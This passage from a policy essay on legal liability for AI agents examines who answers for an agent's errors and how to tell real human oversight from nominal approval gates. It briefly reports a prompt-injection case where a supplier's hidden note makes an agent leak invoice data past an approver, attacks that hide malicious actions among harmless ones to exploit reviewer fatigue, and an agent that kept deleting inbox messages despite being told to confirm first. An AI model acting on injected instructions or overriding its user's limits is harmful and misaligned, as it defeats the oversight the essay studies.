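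Htin would make this explicit by placing duties on the organisations. Deployers would have to design the reviewer's role around what people can actually do, and train reviewers on how the system fails. Developers would have to show that their systems are robust, and would be presumed negligent if a harm were unexplained. Both would have to monitor the system after release and report failures.

Htin goes too far in arguing that a regulator who requires a task people cannot reliably perform is effectively requiring a breach of duty. Negligence law requires reasonable care, and a court can find that an overseer took reasonable care despite missing an undetectable error. Under Htin's proposal, a developer could rebut the presumption by showing that it followed a recognised risk-management standard, so a victim such as Daniel might recover nothing from the developer even though the summary was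 misleading. Htin accepts some of this risk to avoid strict liability, which could discourage innovation and open-source development.

### Terms that make the user responsible

Developers can also use contracts to move responsibility to their customers. In the Singapore group's invented case, users "remain responsible for actions by the agent" under the provider's terms, which they may not expect. Similar terms for Marta's employer might also require a person to review every deletion.

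Such a clause may decide whether the developer or the events company bears the €20,000. It does not bind Daniel, who never agreed to it, but it could still hurt him. IMDA notes that a disclaimer may affect whether a duty of care exists or how far it extends. The developer could also cite the clause as evidence that it reasonably expected a competent person to check.

Requiring customers to review an agent's actions is fair if they get the information to do so. *The contractual vacuum*, which concerns public agencies that buy AI, argues that a reviewer without the contractual rights or technical means to understand an output is not exercising real legal oversight. On that view, a developer that requires customers to review deletions should have to show them how the agent matched the files.

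Customers often cannot negotiate such terms. The Singapore group worried that if every company in the chain disclaims responsibility, end users will bear all the risk, and it pointed to Singapore's statutes on unfair terms as a partial limit. It also described a more helpful clause. A company whose agent buys goods, and whose staff review the purchases only once a week, could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within a week, so that staff could still act on what the review finds.

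Contracts are especially important in the EU. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that until the AI Act's postponed oversight duties apply, contracts will determine whether the human fallback is real, if anything does.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

A revised Product Liability Directive lets some victims claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. EU countries must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date. If the events company installed its agent in 2025, the old rules apply, unless the developer has since updated the agent so substantially that it counts as a new product.

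The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes producers liable even for defects that arise from what a system learns after release. If a producer withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The producer may rebut these presumptions.

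The directive also limits how far having a nominal operator can protect a producer from liability. A producer cannot reduce what it owes a victim because someone else's act contributed to the harm. Unlike Tesla in the Key Largo case, it must pay in full and then seek a contribution from that person or their employer. It also cannot exclude this liability in its terms of use.

The approver could still matter in deciding whether the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. A developer could argue that the agent was safe as designed because it had an approval gate. The court would then have to examine whether the gate gave the approver enough information to catch the mistake.

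Daniel, however, would not benefit from any of this, because the directive covers only certain kinds of loss.

| What happens | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The agent deletes Daniel's pictures for a client | No, because he used the data for professional purposes |
| The agent deletes a family's own holiday pictures | Yes |
| The agent sends someone's money to the wrong account | No, because the loss is purely financial |
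| The agent deletes a medication record and a patient comes to physical harm | Yes |

The directive does not cover many of the mistakes that office agents are likely to make. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company that loses its database has to rely on contract or negligence law. The directive also generally does not make a deployer liable unless the deployer counts as a manufacturer, for example because it substantially modified the product. Negligence law would therefore still govern the company's decision to switch off the 30-day recovery.

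### The AI Liability Directive and calls to revive it

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to help victims who have to prove fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. It would have applied to any loss that national law recognised, so it might have covered Daniel's loss.

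Even so, Marta's approval could have been a problem for Daniel. According to a recital, the directive did not need to cover harm from a human's assessment and action where the AI had only provided information or advice. Daniel could have replied that the agent both proposed and carried out the deletion. But the defendants would have had an incentive to describe the approval as the real decision, and an approval gate would have made that description more plausible.

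The Commission announced the proposal's withdrawal in February 2025 and has not proposed a successor. The subject came up again after AI companies' agents entered outside organisations' systems, as OpenAI's did in the Medicare breach. Interviewed in October 2026 for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute named Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss among the members of the European Parliament who see gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, maintained that the AI Act was enough to address the risks of autonomous agents. The Act lets regulators supervise and fine companies, but a fine does not compensate Daniel.

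### California's rule against blaming the AI

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from raising the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If Daniel's loss had happened there, neither the developer nor the events company could have relied on the argument that Air Canada tried.

AB 316 still lets defendants argue about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The developer could not argue that the agent acted alone, but it could argue that Marta approved the deletion. A company with a human approver never had much need to blame the agent, so the statute does little to stop companies from blaming a nominal operator. If anything, it makes an approver more useful to them, because they can no longer argue that the agent acted alone.

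California's rules on shared fault protect Daniel better because they let a victim collect all of a financial loss from any defendant who is partly at fault. Shifting blame to Marta would not by itself stop him from recovering that loss in full.

AB 316 also does not settle which company must pay when several companies' systems interact. Srinivasan (2026) points out that a deployer may not know which other agents its agent called on. If the events company's agent had asked another company's service to identify duplicates, Daniel would have to consider another defendant and obtain another set of logs.

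### The German ruling on Google's AI summaries

In June 2026, a court in Munich rejected a related defence from Google that relied on human checking. So (2026) reports in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that some AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search engine, had falsely linked two local publishers to scams. The court held Google liable because the summaries were the company's own words and an expression of its business activities. According to Schneier, it rejected the defences that "users can check for themselves" and that people generally know not to trust AI blindly.

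The rejected defence would have made every reader a nominal reviewer. Readers who checked might have avoided a false belief, but the publishers could not control whether anyone checked. Similarly, Daniel could not see Marta's screen or make her look more carefully.

The comparison has limits. Google published the summaries itself, while an agent's developer supplies a tool that another company uses, so the ruling supports a claim against the events company more than one against the developer. Google's readers also had no duty to check anything, whereas checking was part of Marta's job. The ruling may also be overturned, since Europe Sun's *German court holds Google responsible for AI search errors* reported that Google planned to appeal.

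### The case for naming a human

Someone else has to answer for the harm an AI agent causes, because the agent has no money to pay compensation and cannot go to prison. Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026) describes a paper that rejects legal personality for AI and argues that liability must ultimately attach to natural or legal persons. Legal persons include companies, however. Daniel needs a defendant he can identify and who can pay, and the events company fits better than Marta does.

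A stronger argument for personal liability is that it encourages care. If Marta might have to pay, she has a reason to refuse vague requests and insist on better summaries. Engineers and auditors work this way. Their signatures are valuable partly because they can withhold them, and a client who wants one has to provide the information they need. But these professionals usually have specialist training and a licence, and they charge for the time a proper check takes. Marta has none of these advantages, and her employer could give the task to someone less demanding.

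Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers agents that commit crimes while following a lawful instruction, perhaps by hiring people who do not know what their task is for. The agent cannot have criminal intent, and the humans may have none either, so there may be nobody to hold responsible. Krook proposes offences for users based on intent or recklessness, and strict liability for risks that are common knowledge. Developers would face strict liability offences for public harm and systemic risks.

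Recklessness is a fair basis for punishing someone in Marta's position. If she had known that the agent was deleting other people's files and carried on approving, a prosecutor could rely on an existing legal theory. Strict liability for commonly known risks is much harder to justify. Everyone knows that agents make mistakes, but that would not have helped Marta tell which of a thousand similar requests was wrong.

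### When blaming the approver protects someone else

The main objection to holding approvers personally liable is that liability cannot prevent harm they have no means of detecting. Passi and Singh warn that users who lack the authority or resources to supervise agents may become "liability sponges", much like the people in Elish's moral crumple zones. *The Law of Stop* (2026) makes the same criticism of oversight rules and adds that sometimes the safest design is for the machine to stop itself before calling a person.

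Blaming the approver can also give whoever could have prevented the harm less reason to do so. In the earlier example, comparing file contents would cost the developer €2,000 a year and prevent nearly €20,000 in losses. If the developer had to pay for all those losses, it would save money by making this fix. But if courts consistently put 95% of the fault on approvers and made each defendant pay only its own share, the developer would expect to pay €1,000 a year, which is less than the fix would cost. With these figures, the fix saves the developer money only if its share of the fault is above about 10%.

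*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a similar concern from the legal scholar Melanie Fink, that more intensive human oversight may come with weaker safeguards elsewhere. A developer might weaken those safeguards in good faith, assuming that the human will catch whatever the software misses. Besides liability, developers have other reasons to fix faults, including public criticism, lost customers and regulators.

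These objections are convincing when an approver lacks effective control, but they don't justify immunity for everyone who supervises an agent. The manager who switched off the 30-day recovery had the information and time to consider the risk. An approver who sees a clear warning and ignores it has also contributed to the harm. The French rule on employees shows that the law can protect most staff from personal claims without taking anything from the victim, because the employer still has to pay.

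### Proposals for liability without fault

Strict liability would let Daniel recover without proving that anyone was careless. The Singapore group discussed a version in which the law names one company to compensate the victim first. That company could then seek contributions from the others, as insurers can under Britain's scheme for self-driving cars. Daniel would have his €20,000 while the events company and the developer argued about summaries and storage settings.

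Some of the group saw this as a fair way to spare victims a technical dispute. Others worried that open-ended liability would deter companies from offering agents, that users would become careless, and that companies would be treated the same whether or not they had invested in testing. The last concern is only partly right, since a company whose agent causes fewer losses would pay less. The group also discussed compromises, such as a cap on damages or strict liability only for high-risk uses.

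Whether such a system can work may depend on insurance. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that strict liability for deployers could become an obstacle to using agents unless companies have practical ways to manage and insure the risk. An insurer can price the risk of losing a few files fairly easily, but would find it much harder to price the risk that an agent deletes a customer's entire archive or breaks into another company's systems.

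The debate is also active in the United States. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability to enforce AI safety, which will likely cause disputes over who pays. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees the remaining gaps as especially serious for the companies that develop the underlying models.

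The think tank interface has proposed five levels of autonomy for AI agents, in a scheme modelled on Britain's Automated Vehicles Act. At the lowest levels, where the agent does narrow tasks under substantial oversight, users would bear most of the liability. Liability would shift towards developers as users lost control. This follows the sensible principle that responsibility should go with control. But Marta's agent did a narrow task and asked for permission every time, so it would probably be classed near the bottom of the scale. Unless someone tested whether she could actually catch its mistakes, the scheme could leave her side responsible for an error that only the developer could easily have prevented.

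## Telling a working oversight rule from a nominal one

People who supervise AI agents, like those who supervise partially automated cars, stop expecting mistakes because the system is right nearly all the time. But a rule that works badly for drivers may work well for some agents, and vice versa.

### How supervising an agent differs from supervising a car

| | Supervised car | AI agent | Compared with a car, oversight is |
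|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Seconds | As long as the task can wait | Easier |
| Reviewers | One driver | Several people, or people and software | Easier |
| Undoing a mistake | Rarely possible | Sometimes possible | Easier |
| Standard for judging it | Shared road rules | Often one user's instructions for one task | Harder |
| Where the mistake shows | On the road ahead | Sometimes many steps earlier | Harder |
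| Systems per person | One | Often several | Harder |
| People trying to deceive the system | Rare | A known problem | Harder |

AI agents are easier to oversee than cars mainly because they can usually pause. A car on a motorway keeps moving while the driver thinks, and its records are mostly useful after a crash. An agent about to send a file can usually wait until a second person has read its log.

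A pause helps only if the approver can find the mistake. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable. Unlike a driver, who can see a red light by looking up, this approver can't find the problem by studying the request.

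A red light also means the same thing to every driver, while "summary totals only" was one user's rule for one job. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that control requires "requisite variety", meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way of a goal. Driving demands many responses, but most drivers have practised them. Someone whose agent does bookkeeping in the morning and edits contracts in the afternoon needs to know accounting and law.

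A series of individually reasonable actions can cause harm. Baum and colleagues imagine their research leader's agent declining meetings for a week, each time for a good reason, but mostly with students who need supervision. An approval gate would miss this pattern because it shows up only in a review of the whole week.

Attackers can also exploit a tired approver. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is reliable for the first 25 requests and then becomes less reliable. When the system sent 88% of routine actions for review, an attacker who hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones succeeded 40% of the time. When the system sent only 26%, the same attack failed. Turan assumed the rate of fatigue instead of measuring it in people, so the simulation shows that extra review can backfire but doesn't establish how often this happens.

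An AI agent is probably easier to oversee than an automated vehicle when it proposes one well-defined action that can wait, and harder when it works through a long, open-ended task. A rule that treats both kinds of task the same will probably fail for the long, open-ended ones.

### Seven questions an inspector could ask

Whether a rule creates nominal operators is partly a factual question, and an outsider could answer much of it from the company's records.

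| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Does the approver see the facts that matter? | The actual approval screen, showing a known mistake |
| Do they have time? | Requests per person per day and time spent on each |
| Do they know enough? | Training records and results on test cases |
| Can they refuse without penalty? | Work targets, appraisals and what happened after past refusals |
| Does anyone measure refusals and missed errors? | Catch rates for planted errors, and how often people refuse good requests |
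| Does the duty end when control does? | Contracts and internal rules on responsibility |
| Is whoever could redesign the system also liable? | The same documents, and the law that applies |

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information helps people reject an AI agent's unsafe requests. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. With a bare prompt, they approved 55% of the unsafe requests. This fell to 32.5% when they could see the user's original instructions and a full log in time order, and to 24.2% when the screen combined the same facts into one statement of what the action would do. Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts, and the further gain from combining them could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, people would probably approve a larger share of unsafe requests at work, where such requests are much rarer.

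The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), already asks several of these questions about decisions that affect individuals. In *Human review*, it expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough independence to challenge the system, and to log the decisions that reviewers override. Its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, adds that a person must consider each decision before it takes effect, so occasional spot checks do not count as meaningful involvement.

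An inspector also has to look at each kind of decision separately. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a recruitment process in which a manager weighs up the successful candidates but rejects low-scoring ones with a click. The ICO treats the rejections as solely automated, even though the same manager handles both groups.

The power to refuse also has to work technically. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and did not stop when told to. The instruction was not a real approval gate, because nothing outside the agent enforced it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes tracing an action from approval to its final effect to check that a refusal blocks it. The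 author's own approval queue failed this audit. An inspector could run a similar test by refusing a harmless action and seeing whether it happens.

Refusal can also hurt the person who refuses. A reviewer whose bonus depends on clearing 60 cases an hour loses money by stopping to investigate one, even if the reviewer has the authority to refuse under the job description.

The last two questions in the table concern liability. Britain's transition demand gives the driver a defined moment when responsibility returns. The equivalent rule for an AI agent is that a person's approval covers only the action shown on the screen. If the agent later changes the recipient or the amount, the approval should lapse, and the approver should not be liable for the result.

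### Planting errors to measure oversight

Planting errors among the requests that reviewers check shows how many bad requests get through. Ordinary logs cannot show this, and reviewers' own assessments of how well they did are less reliable.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers work with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. In one condition, the faulty code passed the available checks, and the researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. The programmers fixed the fault in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

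Keystroke rate was not a useful indicator either, because it did not differ clearly between programmers who fixed the fault and those who missed it. Those who fixed it spent more of their time not typing, 62% compared with 43%, perhaps because they were reading. Total time was a better indicator, at 10.8 minutes for successful tasks and 5.8 for failures.

The study also suggests that programmers' extra vigilance after a visible failure fades quickly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the faulty task came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the result is a reason to plant errors at irregular intervals all year instead of in one annual exercise.

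Planted errors should include omissions as well as false statements. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that none caught were all omissions. People may miss different kinds of errors, but a test with only false statements would not show whether they notice missing information.

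A useful test also needs enough cases. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. If the reviewer catches 80 of 100, the margin is about 8 points. The company must also count mistaken refusals and make sure that approving a planted error does no damage.

### Three approvals for a $900 million mistake

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to Revlon's lenders. It mistakenly also sent them almost $894 million of the loan itself, which was not due until 2023. The case shows how an approval gate can fail even when three people use it, although no AI agent was involved.

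JD Supra's *Too Complex to Succeed* describes Citibank's "six-eye" procedure, in which one person entered a payment, a second checked it and a third approved it. According to Cadwalader's *When Six Eyes Just Aren't Enough*, the software sent payments outside the bank unless someone overrode the default. BTW Media reports that the instructions required staff to fill in three fields to keep the money inside, but all three people thought one was enough. The final warning showed neither the total nor that the principal would leave the bank.

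If three reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, only 0.8% of errors get past all three, but if they miss the same errors because they share a mistaken belief, 20% still do. Splitting an agent's actions among several reviewers therefore helps only if they check different things or use different information.

The case also shows the limits of reversing a transfer. Citibank noticed the error the next day and sent recall notices, but Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *No 500m Windfall for Lenders in Mistaken Wire Transfer Case* (2022) reports that some lenders refused to return their shares, about $500 million in total. Insurance Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022) reports that an appeals court allowed the bank to recover the money two years later. That wait might have ruined a customer with less money, and a fraudster would have disappeared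 before anyone could sue.

### Rewriting a weak rule

The rule "a human must approve every significant action" does not define "significant", so the company can decide what needs approval. It also does not specify what the human should see, how many requests one person may handle, or who pays if the approval is mistaken. A stronger version for a company whose agent makes payments might read as follows (the figures are only examples).

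- **Actions.** The payment system blocks any payment above €10,000, and any payment to an account that is new or has changed in the past 90 days, until a person approves it.
- **Information.** The approver sees the full amount, the destination account, any change since the last payment and the source of that change.
- **Workload.** One person handles at most 40 of these requests a day and has at least five minutes for each. Any others wait.
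- **Refusal.** If nobody answers, the payment does not go out. The company may not penalise an employee for an honest refusal.
- **Records.** The company stores what the screen showed, the answer and the time taken. It plants 100 errors a year and reports the results to a named director, who must suspend the agent's payments if people catch fewer than 80.
- **Responsibility.** The company repays anyone who loses money through a wrong payment within ten working days, whether or not someone approved it. It can then claim against the developer. An employee is personally liable only for approving a wrong payment deliberately or recklessly.

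Suppose an accounting firm's agent pays bills for clients. A fraudster posing as Brandt Packaging, a real supplier, emails new bank details. The agent updates its records and two days later prepares to pay Brandt €84,000 from a client's account. Ines, an employee, approves payments.

| | Weak rule | Stronger rule |
|---|---|---|
| Requests Ines handles | All 300 of the day's payments, because the firm calls them all significant | The 12 that meet the definition |
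| What she sees | The supplier's real name, the correct amount and an invoice number | Also that the account changed two days ago because of an email |
| What she can do | Approve within about 20 seconds or fall behind | Phone Brandt on the number already on file |
| Likely result | The money goes to the fraudster | Brandt denies the change and Ines refuses |
| If she approves it anyway | The client has to establish who is liable, and the firm and developer can both point to Ines | The firm repays €84,000 and can pursue the developer |
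| What the firm learns | That a human approved the payment | What she saw, how long she took and how often staff miss such errors |

The new information and the extra time do most to prevent the loss, and the responsibility clause determines who pays if it happens anyway. The client might also recover the loss under the weak rule, because the firm probably owes its clients a duty to handle their money carefully, but the client might have to sue.

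The stronger rule has gaps. A fraudster who changed the bank details and waited 91 days for an €8,000 bill would avoid human approval. The client would still get the money back, so the firm would have a reason to add another check if such losses became common.

### What better oversight costs

The stronger rule might need less staff time. At €30 an hour and 250 working days a year, 300 approvals a day at 20 seconds each cost €12,500 a year. Twelve approvals a day at five minutes each cost €7,500, and answering the 100 planted errors adds about €250. But the firm also has to build a better screen, run the tests and insure itself against losses on the payments nobody reviews. Suppliers with new bank details will sometimes wait an extra day for their money.

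Careful approvers also refuse some safe requests. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, approval of safe requests fell from 91.7% with the bare prompt to 85.8% with the best screen, and the typical decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. The added refusals and delay would be a serious drawback for routine edits but a minor one for large payments.

Some approvals take time and add almost no oversight. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 cases, users had let actions through automatically, often to avoid repeated prompts. In 31, the prompts had not explained what a command would do. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. All the reports involve damage, so they cannot show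 how often such prompts prevent it.

### Alternatives to approving each action

People could instead set rules in advance. Yan compared three arrangements among 113 people with no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions.

| Arrangement | Average requests per person | Unauthorised actions blocked |
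|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 60% |
| An AI model allows some actions and refers the rest | 10 | 54% |
| The person sets "allow", "ask" or "never" rules first | 10.9 | 40% |

The standing rules did worst because people rarely used them to settle anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unauthorised actions they were asked about. Writing the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study did not establish why they approved so many. The results suggest that a rule should settle some matters outright, because "ask" only postpones the decision to a time when the person may be less careful.

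A company can also sort actions by how serious and reversible they are. In a case study from IMDA, the software company Dayos lets an agent resolve 60% of its internal IT requests, such as password resets, and audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a repair and an engineer must approve it. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. This lets engineers concentrate on the more serious requests, provided that Dayos has put each type of request in the right group.

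Automated limits can do even better where software can recognise the forbidden result. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where an agent's data came from and blocks actions that would break the user's instructions. In tests with two agents, it cut runs that ended in an unauthorised action from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent, and from 58 to 7 out of 120 for the other. It also stopped each agent from finishing four harmless tasks. But the monitor relied on complete records, and when some were missing it caught only 64% of violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%. People may be most useful for the cases such a monitor marks as uncertain.

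Another option is to make the company strictly liable and let it choose its own precautions. This is attractive for payments, because money can fully compensate for the loss and the company knows whether an approver or a software limit would be cheaper. If strict liability worked perfectly, most of the stronger rule would be unnecessary. It works less well when the company cannot pay or when money is a poor remedy, as when an agent leaks someone's medical history. Lawmakers have a better case for prescribing oversight in those cases than for charges that an insurer can easily refund.

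### What a nominal operator can still do

Defenders of human-control requirements can reply that even a nominal operator has some value. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that effective oversight adds significant costs and undermines the main attraction of agents, that they work alone. For anyone who thinks companies are deploying agents too quickly, this is an advantage. A company that needs a person for every few agents cannot quickly add thousands of agents, and slower growth leaves more time to discover faults.

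A named person also gives investigators someone to question. That person may keep notes, complain about a bad screen or refuse the job. Even poor oversight can still help. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6% of the planted commands, and those would have run without a reviewer.

The reply is reasonable, but a weak rule achieves little of this. It slows deployment only if it limits how many agents each person may supervise. Otherwise the company can put Ines in charge of fifty agents. She can be questioned after a bad payment, but all she can truthfully say is that the request looked normal. The director who chose the screen and set her workload could explain much more.

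A legislature that cannot yet agree on a detailed rule might still keep a weak one, because removing it could leave nobody watching. It could improve the rule with little effort by capping the number of agents each person oversees and protecting employees from personal liability for errors they could not have detected.
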